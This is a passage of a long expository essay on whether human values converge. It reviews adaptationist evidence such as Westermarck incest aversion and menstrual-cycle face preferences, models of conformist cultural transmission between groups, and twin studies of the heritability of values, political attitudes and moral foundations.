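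The two sides agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. Andrews, Gangestad and Matthews (2002), replying to critics of their defence of adaptationism, stood by some of their claims and modified others. *Why isn't everyone an evolutionary psychologist?* rejects the charge that evolutionary hypotheses are untestable, but concedes that they are "actually quite difficult to test" and need other evidence besides psychological studies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, part of the difficulty is that evolutionary psychologists mostly use ordinary psychological methods, such as asking people in many countries what they want in a partner. The answers show at most that a preference is widespread.

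Some of the argument is at cross purposes because "adaptationism" has several meanings. Godfrey-Smith (2001), in *Three Kinds of Adaptationism*, separates them:

- Empirical adaptationism is a claim about nature. It holds that selection is so powerful, and meets so few constraints, that we can explain most of the outcome of evolution by attending to selection alone.
- Explanatory adaptationism is a claim about what matters. It holds that the apparent design of organisms is the big question in biology, and that selection is the answer to it.
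- Methodological adaptationism is advice to researchers. It recommends that they start by looking for adaptation and good design, even if they end up finding something else.

A person can accept any one of these views and reject the others. For example, selection might explain only a small part of what people value and still be the only explanation for whatever looks designed in the human mind. Gould and Lewontin attacked both the empirical claim and the method. Downes (2015) argues in *Evolutionary Psychology, Adaptation and Design* that evolutionary psychologists are closest to the explanatory kind, which he considers a poor principle for organising research on human behaviour. Explanatory adaptationism gives a reason why selection is important, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether a given value is an adaptation.

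### Sibling incest

Westermarck's hypothesis has had unusually good tests, because two societies happened to raise unrelated children together.

Until well into the twentieth century, some families in parts of Taiwan adopted an infant girl and raised her with the son she was to marry. Anthropologists call this a minor marriage. In a major marriage, the couple usually met as adults. In a 1970 study, Arthur Wolf compared 132 minor marriages with 171 major ones. He found that 46 percent of the minor marriages and 11 percent of the major ones had ended in divorce or involved adultery by the wife. He later used household registers from the Japanese colonial period to follow more than 14,000 women. Those in minor marriages divorced more often and had roughly a third fewer children.

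Wolf found that the effect depended on the girl's age when she joined the household. It was strongest when she arrived before she was about three, and much weaker when she arrived later. The low prestige of minor marriage does not easily explain this difference, because the later arrivals entered the same kind of marriage. A hard childhood, which adopted daughters often had, is also an unlikely explanation, since girls who were adopted young but married somebody else did not have unusually few children. It is also hard to explain the aversion as something these girls learned from adults, since the adults wanted the marriage to succeed.

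The second society was the Israeli kibbutz, where children of about the same age slept, ate and played together in communal houses. Joseph Shepher examined 2,769 marriages of people who had grown up this way. Only 14 were between members of the same peer group, and none of those couples had been together throughout the first six years of life.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because a peer group contains very few possible partners. Suppose it included eight people of the opposite sex. If each person chose at random among 500 possible partners, we would expect about 44 marriages within peer groups. With 1,500 possible partners, we would expect about 15, almost exactly the number Shepher found. Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai later interviewed 60 people who had grown up in kibbutzim. Many recalled being attracted to peers or indifferent to them, and few reported an aversion.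 Shor and Simchai argued that social pressure within a close group explained much of the avoidance between peers. The Taiwanese evidence is stronger because the couples did marry, so Wolf could observe how the marriages turned out.

Debra Lieberman, working with Tooby and Cosmides, tested the cue in ordinary families. In their 2003 study, 186 participants ranked 19 acts by how wrong they were, including sex and marriage between a brother and sister who were strangers to the participant. People who had lived longer in childhood with a sibling of the opposite sex judged sibling incest more harshly. This was true whether or not that sibling was a genetic relative, and the attitudes of the participants' parents did not explain it.

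In 2007, Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides tested more closely for evolved design in a study of more than 600 people. An older child can see its mother nursing a newborn, which is excellent evidence that the baby is a sibling. A younger child was not yet born when its older sibling was nursed, so it has to rely on other evidence, such as how long the two have lived together. The researchers therefore predicted that time spent living together would matter for younger siblings but hardly at all for older siblings who had seen their mother care for the baby. They found this pattern in disgust at the thought of sex with the sibling, in moral judgements about incest, and in altruism, measured by favours done and willingness to donate a kidney.

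Rival explanations don't easily account for this. If people lose interest in whatever is familiar, living together should have the same effect on older and younger siblings, and it is unclear why it would make anyone more willing to donate a kidney. If parents teach the aversion, they would have to teach it differently depending on birth order. The evidence is limited to correlations and people's memories of childhood, and an older child who helps with a baby might become protective through general learning. But an explanation invented after the fact would not have predicted a difference between older and younger siblings.

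This mechanism differs from a rule against incest. James Frazer objected to Westermarck that a law would be pointless if nobody wanted to do what it forbade. One answer is that the law covers everyone a society counts as siblings, including those who grew up apart, while the aversion depends on childhood experience. Lieberman's results suggest that the aversion contributes to moral disapproval, but a society still has to decide which relatives the rule covers and what happens to people who break it.

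### Masculine faces and the menstrual cycle

In 1999 Ian Penton-Voak, David Perrett and colleagues reported that women preferred more masculine male faces at the fertile time of the menstrual cycle than at other times. One of their experiments had 39 participants. They proposed that masculine features are a sign of good genes but that masculine men make less devoted fathers, so a woman could have gained by choosing a devoted partner and having an affair with a more masculine man when she was likely to conceive.

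Like the explanation of incest aversion, this one starts from a plausible ancestral problem and makes a precise prediction about a cue. Many small studies seemed to support it, but by 2014 two teams had pooled the results and reached opposite conclusions. Kelly Gildersleeve, Martie Haselton and Melissa Fales combined 134 effects from 50 studies and found that women's preferences did shift towards supposed signs of good genes, mainly when they were judging men as short-term partners. Wendy Wood and colleagues pooled 58 reports and found little support. The few positive effects had shrunk over the years and occurred only in published work, which suggested that studies with negative results were going unpublished.

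Early studies usually estimated fertility by counting days from a woman's last period, as she remembered it, and the boundaries of the fertile phase varied between studies. This put many women in the wrong phase and allowed researchers, perhaps without realising it, to choose the boundaries that gave the clearest result.

Benedict Jones, Lisa DeBruine and colleagues avoided this problem in 2018 by measuring hormones in the saliva of 584 heterosexual women, whom they tested repeatedly over several weeks. The women generally preferred the more masculine version of a man's face, but the researchers found no compelling evidence that this preference changed with the women's hormone levels. That same year, Urszula Marcinkowska and colleagues measured hormones in just over a hundred Polish women and also found no shift in preferences for masculine faces. Christine Harris had found no shift in an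 earlier study of more than 250 women.

The best evidence is now against the shift, at least for faces. This counts against the charge that adaptationist hypotheses are untestable, since researchers tested this one and it failed. But getting that result took almost twenty years and samples more than ten times as large as the early ones. The failure also leaves the wider theory mostly intact. Egeland (2022), in *Evolutionary Psychology and Normal Science*, uses the philosopher Imre Lakatos's idea that a research programme has a hard core of assumptions, which its members keep when a prediction fails, and a belt of auxiliary hypotheses, which they revise. Evolutionary psychologists can abandon the cycle shift and still believe that women's preferences are adaptations. That is legitimate, but it means that the theory's general success is only a weak reason to accept its next hypothesis about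 a particular value.

### Buller on the kind of adaptation to look for

The philosopher David Buller supports applying evolutionary theory to psychology, but in *Adapting Minds* (2005) he argued that evolutionary psychologists have too narrow a notion of what selection can produce. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they look for organ-like mechanisms, each designed for a special task and no longer evolving. Buller replies that flexibility can itself be an adaptation, and that human traits may still be under selection. He compares social learning to the immune system, a single general system that makes a specific antibody for each pathogen. A widespread value might likewise be a specific product of a general system. If cheating hurts people in every society, people with a general ability to learn from one another might come to hate cheats everywhere, without a mechanism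 specifically for detecting them.

*Darwin in Mind* (Bolhuis, Brown and colleagues, 2011) similarly argues that many human genes have been under recent selection and that experiments often favour general learning processes over specialised modules.

Buller also thinks that evolutionary psychologists neglect other explanations of their data. For example, they attribute some findings about partner choice to an evolved preference for high status, but he thinks people's tendency to pair off with others of similar status explains the findings at least as well.

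Edouard Machery and Clark Barrett replied that Buller had no clear target, because many researchers who study human behaviour share the theories and methods he criticised. Egeland accepts part of their reply and adds that Buller was wrong to deny that selection shaped the mind's mechanisms over our species' history, since virtually everyone who studies behaviour from an evolutionary perspective accepts that it shaped many of them. *Why isn't everyone an evolutionary psychologist?* reports that of 104 papers in two leading journals in 2013, fewer than 1 percent addressed or drew on the theory that the mind consists of many specialised modules. Refuting that theory would leave most of the research unaffected. But Buller's point about rival explanations would still stand, and researchers have to answer it separately for each value.

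### The matching problem

The philosopher Subrena Smith makes a more radical objection in *Is Evolutionary Psychology Possible?* (2019). She argues that evolutionary psychologists cannot show that present-day mental mechanisms correspond to ancestral ones. They would have to identify which ancestral mechanism a modern one descends from, and show that the modern one does the job the ancestral one was selected to do, and does it because of that descent. She calls this the matching problem and believes it has no solution, because we know so little about prehistoric minds.

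Similar mental structures in different people are not enough to show an adaptation, because similar experiences can evidently produce them without inheritance. Maung (2024), in *The matching problem for evolutionary psychiatry*, recounts Smith's example of a region of the cortex associated with reading. Writing is less than 6,000 years old, too recent for selection to have built a reading mechanism, so the region must acquire this role as people learn to read.

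It is also unclear how to count mechanisms. In ProSocial World's *Why Evolutionary Psychology (Probably) Isn’t Possible* (2020), Smith points out that we can describe avoiding predators as one problem or as several smaller ones, each of which we can divide again. If the number of problems is arbitrary, so is the number of mechanisms we should expect.

Hagen replies that Smith herself considers it highly plausible that the blink reflex evolved to protect the eye, partly because birds and all groups of mammals have it. He argues that comparison with other species can therefore tell us about our ancestors, and that psychologists can make similar comparisons for attachment, maternal care and the expression of emotion. He admits that traits found only in humans are harder to test, but hopes that genetic evidence will eventually help. He also argues that scientists choose the hypothesis that best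 explains the evidence as a whole and do not need direct proof of every part of it.

The biologist Jerry Coyne makes a similar point in *Did a philosopher make evolutionary psychology impossible?* (2020), on his website Why Evolution Is True. He says nobody could show that the exact nerve pathways behind a behaviour are the same as those of our ancestors, but researchers can instead compare humans with other primates and test predictions. For example, he suggests testing whether less promiscuous men have fewer children. By Symons's standard this would be weak evidence, because it measures reproduction in modern conditions. Steven Pinker, whose comments Coyne published as *Pinker weighs in on the evolutionary psychology is impossible paper* (2020), suspected a political motive behind Smith's argument, but such a motive would not make the argument wrong.

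Smith's conclusion that evolutionary psychology is impossible seems too strong, because evidence about the past can be good without being conclusive. But her argument is a bigger problem for some values than for others. Maung notes that depression involves guilt and shame, which seem uniquely human, so comparison with other species does little to explain it. Psychiatrists have proposed that depression is a broken mechanism, that it is a response that was once useful but no longer is, or that it is still useful, and Maung thinks they have no way to choose between these proposals. Ideas of justice or honour present a similar difficulty. Sexual aversion to siblings is easier to test, because many other primates avoid mating with the relatives they grew up with, and because the hypothesis makes detailed predictions about living people.

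### What selection favoured and what people want

Even if we know for certain that a mechanism is an adaptation, it would be a mistake to infer that people with the mechanism want what selection favoured it for. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* quotes Tooby and Cosmides' remark that individual organisms are best thought of as "adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". Yudkowsky took up the phrase in his November 2007 essay *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*. The wiki uses taste as an example. If our sense of taste maximised fitness, a person who ate too many calories and too few vitamins would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting. Instead, we still have the liking for rich food that served our ancestors well when calories were scarce.

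Parents love their children, and selection presumably favoured that love because loved children were more likely to survive and have children of their own. But parents want their children to be well. They do not secretly want copies of their genes, and most would not care that a sperm bank could produce more copies at less expense. Adoptive parents love their children too. Hagen (1998), in *Response to Buller*, agrees with Buller that it is an error to infer people's motives from evolutionary explanations. He says that some prominent evolutionists have made this error, but denies that most evolutionary psychologists do.

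The Taiwanese couples were not related, so their children ran no special genetic risk, and a person who wanted to maximise fitness would have had no objection to the marriage. On Westermarck's hypothesis, the aversion arose anyway because they had grown up together. A brother and sister who first meet as adults lack this cue and may find each other attractive, even though the risk to their children is real.

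So even if everyone has the same mechanism, who a person feels the aversion towards depends on their childhood. A girl who joined her future husband's household at six months might dread the wedding, while one who joined at ten might not. If they had changed places as infants, we would expect their feelings to change places too. Most people feel the aversion towards their siblings because they usually grew up with them. If the custom were to raise siblings apart and cousins together, people with the same evolved mechanism would be disgusted by the thought of marrying a cousin.

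## How cultural selection makes groups alike inside and different from each other

In the Taiwanese marriages that Arthur Wolf studied, an evolved mechanism produced the aversion between spouses raised together, but custom determined who grew up with whom. Some customs spread while others die out. Several schools of thought treat this as a second kind of selection, which acts on what people learn from each other. If they are right, cultural selection could have shaped even values that don't affect how many children people have. The schools disagree about how accurately people copy ideas, whether culture serves human genes, and how much of the mind people inherit.

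### Memes and the accuracy of copying

Richard Dawkins introduced the idea of the meme in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). He argued that genes evolve because they are replicators, things that copy themselves with very few mistakes, and suggested that tunes, ideas and fashions are replicators too. Memes compete for people's limited attention and memory, so a belief that spreads easily can become common whether or not it benefits the people who hold it. For example, a religion whose members are taught to make converts has an advantage over one whose members are not.

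The anthropologist Dan Sperber objected that people do not copy ideas accurately enough for cultural selection to work this way. According to Gil-White's account of the dispute in *Let the meme be (a meme)* (2008), a gene might mutate once in a million replications, so even slight selection can have large effects over time. But hardly anybody retells a story exactly. Sperber argued that if an idea changes every time someone passes it on, selection may have no stable idea to favor.

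Sperber's alternative is cultural attraction, in which people reconstruct what they hear using what they already know and expect, and different people tend to make the same changes. Suppose a camp has a complicated rule about meat, with separate portions for the hunter's parents, his wife's parents and the owner of the arrow. Children who half remember the rule might each settle on equal shares, which are easier to remember, and equal sharing would then become the custom without anyone having copied it from someone else.

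Gil-White agrees that memes are not replicators in Dawkins' original sense but denies that this matters. The effect of errors depends on their rate relative to the strength of selection, so strong selection can keep a population close to a favoured design even if individuals often make mistakes. A learner who consults several people can also correct a mistake that only one of them makes.

Cultural attraction gives some support to the idea that values converge. If people everywhere have similar minds and distort ideas in the same direction, separate societies should end up with similar ideas. But attraction does not always make societies alike. Manning, Thompson and Morgan (2024), in *Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors*, note that the theory also allows for attractors that depend on the local environment, and for groups whose members settle on an arbitrary convention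 so that they can deal with each other, as mathematicians do with their notation.

### Why memetics faded

*Why Did Memetics Fail?* (Chvaja, 2020) compares memetics with gene-culture coevolution, a more successful rival that Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson began to develop in the 1970s and Joseph Henrich later extended. The *Journal of Memetics* published only 41 original studies between 1997 and 2005, and closed for lack of good submissions. Memeticists had put much of their effort into deciding what a meme was, but they had no practical way to test their answers. Some located memes in the brain, as patterns of neurons or as the information stored there. Others thought pots, knives and songs were the memes, and the ideas behind them were the memes' effects.

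Chvaja traces the problem to Dawkins' gene-centred view of evolution, in which selection needs discrete units that copy themselves. Dawkins' followers therefore had to find such units in culture. Boyd and Richerson instead wrote mathematical models of how traits spread among learners. These models did not require exact boundaries between traits, and experimenters could test the learning rules they assumed.

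Chvaja measures a theory's success by how many scientists adopt it, so his history does not show that memetics was false. Much of memetics survives in other theories. Cultural evolution researchers still study which ideas people notice and remember, and they accept that an idea can spread while harming those who hold it. In 2019 Susan Blackmore, one of the few prominent memeticists left, asked whether memetics was the same theory as conventional cultural evolution, in which case she might as well give up on memetics.

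### Culture and reproduction

Most memeticists held that much of culture spreads without helping people reproduce, and that it sometimes harms them. Blackmore thought that memes at first helped people reproduce but later became able to spread without doing so. She and others regarded religion as a harmful example. Gene-culture theorists think that the ability to learn from others is an adaptation, and that what people learn is often, but not always, useful.

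Henrich (2023), in *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human*, describes 27 Americans who set out to cross the Isthmus of Darien in Panama in 1854. They were experienced frontiersmen, but they could not feed themselves in a forest where the Cuna people had long prospered, and six died. The Cuna had canoes, fishing gear and knowledge of plants that had accumulated over generations.

People often benefit from a custom without understanding it. Traditional recipes in the Americas add wood ash to maize meal, which releases niacin and prevents the disease pellagra. When researchers asked about the ash, people said it was just their custom and not necessary. A cook who insisted on a reason for every ingredient might have left the ash out. Henrich argues that selection therefore favoured people who trusted what they learned from others, often over their own experience and intuitions.

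Culture can also affect which genes spread, as dairy farming did with the gene for digesting milk. Chvaja describes a hypothesis that extends this to moral emotions. Once groups began to punish people who broke their norms, people prone to shame and guilt would have got into less trouble and left more descendants. If that is right, some of our shared psychology evolved to make us absorb local norms, whatever they are. The same adaptation could make the camp member feel guilty about eating alone and the shopkeeper feel guilty about favouring a cousin.

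### Mechanisms that people learn

In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), the psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that children acquire several of the special mechanisms for learning from others through the people around them, whereas gene-culture theorists generally think that natural selection built these mechanisms. Her examples include the abilities to imitate and to work out what others are thinking. Heyes's model is literacy, because people acquire the mechanism for reading only by learning to read. She thinks genes supply a more sociable temperament than other apes have, a tendency to attend to other people, and unusually powerful general abilities to learn and remember.

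If Heyes is right, a mental mechanism can be complex without depending on a large set of specialised genes. The genetic argument that human minds are alike would then not show that everyone has the mechanism, and people who grew up without the relevant experience might lack it. Finding it in every known society would not refute her, because every society might teach it. A better test would be whether it develops in children who have not had the experience she thinks they need.

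### Whom people copy

Gene-culture theorists use the term "learning biases" for the rules that guide what people copy. Someone with a success bias copies people who do well, such as hunters who bring home a lot of meat. But it can be hard to tell who is skilled, so a newcomer may show a prestige bias and watch the people everyone else is watching. Henrich thinks this bias explains why people defer to those they admire even when they have no reason to fear them, since deferring lets them stay close enough to learn.

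In this literature, conformity means a disproportionate tendency to copy the majority, which is narrower than the everyday sense of the word. If 60 percent of a group hold a norm, a person who copies a random member has a 60 percent chance of acquiring it, and a conformist has a higher chance. *Frequency of Behavior Witnessed and Conformity in an Everyday Social Context* points out that psychologists usually use the term more broadly, but that only the disproportionate tendency automatically keeps groups uniform inside and different from each other.

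The biases can work together. Chvaja cites an experiment in which participants copied more successful people when they could identify them, and copied the more common strategy when everyone had been equally successful.

### A model with two camps

The model that Henrich and Boyd (1998), in *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences*, take from earlier work by Boyd and Richerson shows what conformity does to a group. Suppose there are two possible norms about meat. A hunter must either share his kill with everybody or feed his own family first. Let *p* be the share of a camp's members who hold the sharing norm. Each child observes three adults at random. If all three agree, the child adopts their norm. If they split two to one, a child who copied one of them at random would adopt the majority norm with a probability of 2/3. Conformity raises that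 to 2/3 + *D*/3, where *D* lies between 0 and 1. The share of sharers in the next generation is then

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)(2/3 + *D*/3) + 3*p*(1 − *p*)²(1/3 − *D*/3)

and after some algebra

change in *p* = *D* × *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1)

The last factor is positive if more than half the camp holds the sharing norm and negative if fewer than half do, so the majority grows unless *D* is zero, in which case nothing changes.

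Let *D* be 0.3, so that a child who sees a two-to-one majority follows it about 77 percent of the time instead of 67. One camp starts with 55 percent sharers and the other with 45. In the first generation the change is 0.3 × 0.55 × 0.45 × 0.1, or less than one percentage point, but the pull gets stronger as the majorities grow:

| Generation | Sharers in the first camp | Sharers in the second camp |
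|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 45% |
| 5 | 60% | 40% |
| 10 | 69% | 31% |
| 15 | 83% | 17% |
| 20 | 94% | 6% |
| 30 | 99.8% | 0.2% |

After twenty generations, or about 500 years, the camps have nearly opposite norms. All their members use the same learning rule, and neither camp has any special need for its norm. The small initial difference between them could have been an accident.

The result does not depend on this particular formula. *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* uses a different one and also finds that even weak conformity eventually makes the initially more common trait universal. However, Denton, Liberman and Feldman (2022) found in *Polychotomous traits and evolution under conformity* that when there are more than two norms, some forms of conformity and anti-conformity lead to lasting mixtures, cycles or chaos.

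### Contact between the camps

Neighbouring groups trade and intermarry, which tends to make them alike. Henrich and Boyd imagine two peoples with different ideas about the right bride price, and suppose that 5 percent of each learn their ideas from the other. If people copy at random, the gap shrinks by a tenth in each generation, and only about an eighth remains after twenty. (Henrich and Boyd say it shrinks by 5 percent, which would be right if only one people learned from the other.) So faithful copying alone cannot explain why cultural boundaries last.

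Conformity can preserve the difference if contact is limited. If 2 percent of each camp learn from the other camp in every generation, and *D* is still 0.3, the camps settle at about 92.5 and 7.5 percent sharers. If 5 percent do, conformity is too weak to preserve the difference, and any slight imbalance eventually leads both camps to the same norm. The limit on such learning is about 4.5 percent, or about 11.5 percent if *D* is 0.9.

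Henrich and Boyd also used simulations to find out how strong a tendency to conform natural selection would favour. John Tooby had suggested that conformity would be harmful in a changing environment, because it would stop people from adopting a new and better behaviour while it was still rare. In the simulations, the environment changed from time to time, and people could learn from it directly as well as from each other. Strong conformity still evolved under a wide range of conditions, with *D* often rising above 0.9. But Manning and colleagues cite later models that favour moderate conformity, including one in which populations that became too conformist tended to die out when conditions changed.

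### A preference that everyone shares

So far the model treats the two norms as equally attractive. Suppose instead that people everywhere have a slight inborn preference for sharing. We can represent it by adding a term *s*:

change in *p* = *p*(1 − *p*) × [*D*(2*p* − 1) + *s*]

If *s* is 0.05 and *D* is 0.3, the tipping point falls from 50 percent to about 42 percent. Both camps are above that, so both end up sharing. But a camp where nearly everybody puts family first will keep doing so, because the few sharers still lose more from being rare than they gain from the preference. Sharing spreads from every starting point only if *s* is larger than *D*.

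Shared preferences have more influence when a norm is a matter of degree, such as how much to contribute to a common fund. Conformity draws people towards the group's average, but nothing keeps that average from shifting. Manning and colleagues describe an earlier model by Morgan and Thompson in which even a weak bias that everybody shares eventually determines every group's norm.

Manning and colleagues looked for something that would keep groups different despite a shared bias. When people copied those who were successful, groups in the same environment settled on the same compromise between what worked best and what everyone was biased towards, wherever they had started. Groups stayed different when people benefited from behaving in ways that showed which group they belonged to. This can happen because others punish those who deviate, or because people cooperate more easily with those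 they recognise as members of their own group. In the simulations, groups with similar habits grew less alike until each had its own, unless the shared bias was very strong. The habits a group ended up with depended on where it had started relative to the others.

On this account, similar minds should produce more agreement about some norms than others. A food taboo that marks group membership could differ between neighbouring groups for a very long time. If a norm neither marks membership nor affects how people make a living, Manning and colleagues expect all groups to drift towards whatever the shared bias favours. But almost any visible behaviour can come to mark membership.

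### Why the recombination argument does not apply

Yudkowsky was right to exempt memes in the discussion of *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, because nothing in culture is like the shuffling of genes in sexual reproduction. The founder of a religious community can write new rules about property, marriage and worship in a week, and the members can adopt and teach them as a set. When people mix ideas from different sources, they can choose what to combine and discard what fails. In *Paradox of Diversity in the Collective Brain*, Schimmelpfennig, Razek and colleagues regard such recombination as one of the main sources of large innovations.

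Changing many parts at once can still be difficult. Henrich and Boyd give the example of ships. European builders relied on a heavy keel for strength, while Chinese builders used flat bottoms reinforced by bulkheads. Neither adopted the other's hull after they came into contact, although many people think the Chinese design was better. A European builder who switched would have needed different carpentry skills and materials, and his sailors would have had to learn to handle the new ship. The parts' dependence on one another helped both designs persist, whereas in the genetic argument it makes one design universal.

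Migration also affects genes and norms differently. A useful gene that enters a new population by marriage can spread there from a single carrier. In the model, when a family of sharers joins a camp where everyone puts family first, their children tend to adopt the local norm. Conformity therefore produces uniformity within each camp but not across camps. The genetic argument may show that all humans have the machinery for learning norms, but we cannot infer from it which norms they will learn.

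### Are people conformists?

The model requires people to favour the majority disproportionately, and it is unclear how often they do. *Evidence for Weak or Linear Conformity but Not for Hyper-Conformity* reports an experiment in which people saw cards with drawings or writing on them and then made their own. The more writing they saw, the more likely they were to write, but not disproportionately so. They also had a slight preference for writing. The researchers calculated that if each session displayed the cards made in the previous one, writing would rise to about 80 percent even if the first display had only drawings, so the shared preference would erase the influence of the first display.

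Studies of children and adults have also given mixed results. Manning and colleagues cite one in which three- and four-year-olds went against the majority unless it was unanimous, while seven-year-olds conformed strongly. *Quo nomine vis vocari?* (2026) uses historical records of the names popes have chosen, and finds that models with conformity fit better than models with anti-conformity in most 200-year periods, but worse in some. But *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures* warns that such patterns can have other causes, such as people paying more attention to certain individuals. Differences between groups are much better documented than the role of conformity in producing them.

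### Pressures towards similar norms

Some anthropologists doubt that history has so much influence. Marvin Harris argued that similar technologies in similar environments tend to produce similar ways of organising work, then similar social groups, and finally similar values to justify them. For instance, people who herd cattle on open grassland all have to deal with theft.

Henrich and Boyd reply with cases in which neighbours with the same technology live very differently. The Machiguenga and the Yora occupy overlapping parts of the Peruvian Amazon, but the Machiguenga live in egalitarian family groups and do not raid, while the Yora live in larger, hierarchical groups and often raid the Machiguenga. Useful practices also do not always spread. Peoples in New Guinea did not put feathers on their arrows, although feathers make arrows fly better and coastal peoples had probably seen others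 use them for centuries. These cases are evidence against the idea that the environment fixes every custom, but Harris could still be right about broader features of a society.

Competition between groups is another source of similarity. Biologists had doubted that selection between groups could be important in animals, because migration mixes the groups' genes and groups rarely die out. According to Chvaja, gene-culture theorists think culture is different because norms can keep groups distinct despite migration, and a group can disappear as a culture while its members survive and join the winners. People can also copy a more successful neighbour without any fighting. Soltis, Boyd and Richerson used records of group extinctions in New Guinea to estimate that cultural selection between groups takes 500 to 1,000 years to take effect. The economist Robin Hanson expects selection to keep shaping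 values in the very long run.

Greater contact can reduce the differences between groups faster. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues note that technologies such as printing, broadcasting and the internet make it easier to pass on ideas accurately, which can reduce cultural diversity as well as encourage innovation. In the model of the two camps, this would be like raising the share of people who learn from their neighbours from 2 percent to 5 percent.

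Before 1820 the Nuer and the Dinka of southern Sudan lived next to each other in similar country with the same technology. A Dinka tribe was no larger than its wet-season camp, but the Nuer had a system of descent through the male line that could unite many more people. Henrich and Boyd use the case to show that the environment did not determine either way of life. After 1820 the Nuer conquered much Dinka land, perhaps partly because they could organise on a larger scale. In more than a century there, many of the conquered Dinka took up Nuer practices, but no Nuer became Dinka. The two peoples' customs became more alike, but because the Dinka had been conquered, we cannot conclude that they would have chosen Nuer customs on reflection.

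## What twin, family and DNA studies show about differences in values

Two people who grew up in the same house can disagree about whether loyalty matters more than fairness. Behaviour geneticists try to estimate how much of this disagreement is associated with genetic differences. Their oldest method compares identical twins with fraternal twins.

### The twin method

Identical twins have practically the same DNA, while fraternal twins, like other full siblings, share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Suppose researchers ask many pairs of twins how much they value tradition. The answers correlate at 0.5 for identical twins and at 0.3 for fraternal twins, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 would mean that twins are no more alike than strangers. The simplest model divides the differences between people into a genetic part *A*, a part *C* from whatever makes children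 raised together alike, and a remainder *E*:

identical twins: *A* + *C* = 0.5

fraternal twins: *A*/2 + *C* = 0.3

Subtracting the second line from the first gives *A*/2 = 0.2, so *A* is 40 percent. *C* is then 10 percent and *E* is the remaining 50 percent. *E* covers friends, illnesses and accidents that only one twin had, but also measurement errors, such as a careless answer.

The 40 percent is a share of the differences within one population, so it can change when the population's circumstances do. If every child went to the same kind of school, their environments would differ less, and heritability could rise without any change in anyone's DNA.

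### What the method assumes

The calculation assumes that identical twins' environments are no more similar than fraternal twins' in any way that affects the trait. Critics such as the political scientist Evan Charney doubt this, because identical twins spend more time together and people treat them more alike. If this extra similarity raised identical twins' correlation from 0.45 to 0.5, the true heritability would be 30 percent rather than 40. Defenders reply that people may treat identical twins alike because the twins behave alike. They also point out that twins whose parents were mistaken about their type mostly resemble each other as much as their actual type would predict.

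The simple method also assumes that people choose partners without regard to the trait, which is plainly false for politics. If conservatives marry conservatives, fraternal twins will share more than half of the relevant genes. If they share 60 percent, the same two correlations give a heritability of 50 percent and no effect of shared environment, so the simple method would underestimate the role of genes.

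Cultural inheritance can also look like genetic inheritance. *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* describes a 1979 model in which parents pass on both genes and culture. If a child gets half of its culture from each parent, cultural similarity declines between more distant relatives exactly as genetic similarity does. Researchers then need data on families separated by adoption, for example, to distinguish the effects of culture from those of genes.

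Adding other relatives helps check some of these assumptions. Hatemi, Hibbing and colleagues, in *Not by Twins Alone*, included the twins' parents and other siblings in a study of political beliefs, and their estimates of genetic influence rose for most attitudes. Kandler, Instinske and Bell (2025), in *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation*, used a similar design with 1,440 German families and twins averaging 15, 21 and 27 years old, which also let them compare the sources of differences at different ages. These designs also make assumptions about how parents influence children, but different ones.

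### Values, politics and morality

Psychologists often sort personal values along Shalom Schwartz's two dimensions. One contrasts concern for others with concern for one's own success and power, and the other contrasts openness to change with a preference for security and tradition. Twito and Knafo-Noam reviewed all the published twin studies of such values in *Beyond culture and the family* (2020). Identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins in most studies and for most values. The statistically significant heritability estimates ranged from 24.5 to 85.7 percent, and the effects of shared environment were generally weaker. This range is too wide to give a typical figure, and it leaves out estimates too small to reach significance. One study of ten values found genetic effects of about 11 to 38 percent on nine of them and none on achievement.

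The weak effect of shared environment is surprising, since parents try to pass on their values. In a study of 399 pairs of twins aged 7 to 11 and their parents, children resembled their parents in values mainly because of shared genes. The largest source of differences between children was experiences that family members did not share.

Political attitudes have been studied more. *Genes, Culture and Conservatism* summarises the earlier work, including a large study of Virginian twins and their relatives in which genes accounted for an estimated 65 percent of the variation in general conservatism among men and 45 percent among women. The estimate was 56 percent in a study of twins raised in different homes, who could not have copied one another as children. One team found no sign of genetic influence on conservatism before the age of 20 and clear signs afterwards, perhaps because people living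 at home have less opportunity to form political views that suit them.

A later analysis pooled data on more than 12,000 twin pairs from nine studies in five democracies over four decades. It found genetic influence on almost every measure of ideology. The exception was a question asking people to place themselves between "left" and "right", although people with quite different attitudes may choose the same label.

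The results for morality are more mixed. According to moral foundations theory, developed by Jonathan Haidt and others, people's moral judgements draw on at least five basic concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Kevin Smith and colleagues tested the theory on Australian twins and found that the strength of these concerns was neither heritable nor stable over time. *Are Moral Intuitions Heritable?* notes that this was then the only direct test, and that it cast doubt on an assumption shared by two leading theories of moral psychology. Haidt replied on the website of his book *The Righteous Mind* that the very short questionnaire Smith's team improvised for the first round, around 2008, was too poor to show anything about stability and could show little about heritability.

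Measurement error does lower heritability estimates, so the complaint is fair, but it may not explain the whole result. A reanalysis that deliberately made choices favouring genetic influence still estimated heritability at only 12 to 14 percent with a ten-item questionnaire and 23 to 24 percent with a better twenty-item one. Models with no genetic influence fitted the data just as well.

Zakharin and Bates (2022), in *Testing heritability of moral foundations*, used two twin studies with 2,020 participants and reached the opposite conclusion. They estimated a heritability of 49 percent for concerns about individuals (care and fairness) and 66 percent for concerns that bind groups together (loyalty, authority and purity). Their estimates are for what several questionnaire scales had in common, which removes much of the measurement error and usually produces higher figures.

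Timothy Bates has also studied utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that does the most good overall. He used data on 439 identical and 627 fraternal twins, as Kara-Yakoubian (2025) reports in *Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking*. Heritability was 58 percent for the belief that we should help everyone impartially and 42 percent for willingness to harm some people for the greater good. The genetic influences on the two were largely separate, so a person inclined to care about strangers as much as relatives need not be inclined to harm some people to help others.

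### Looking at the DNA

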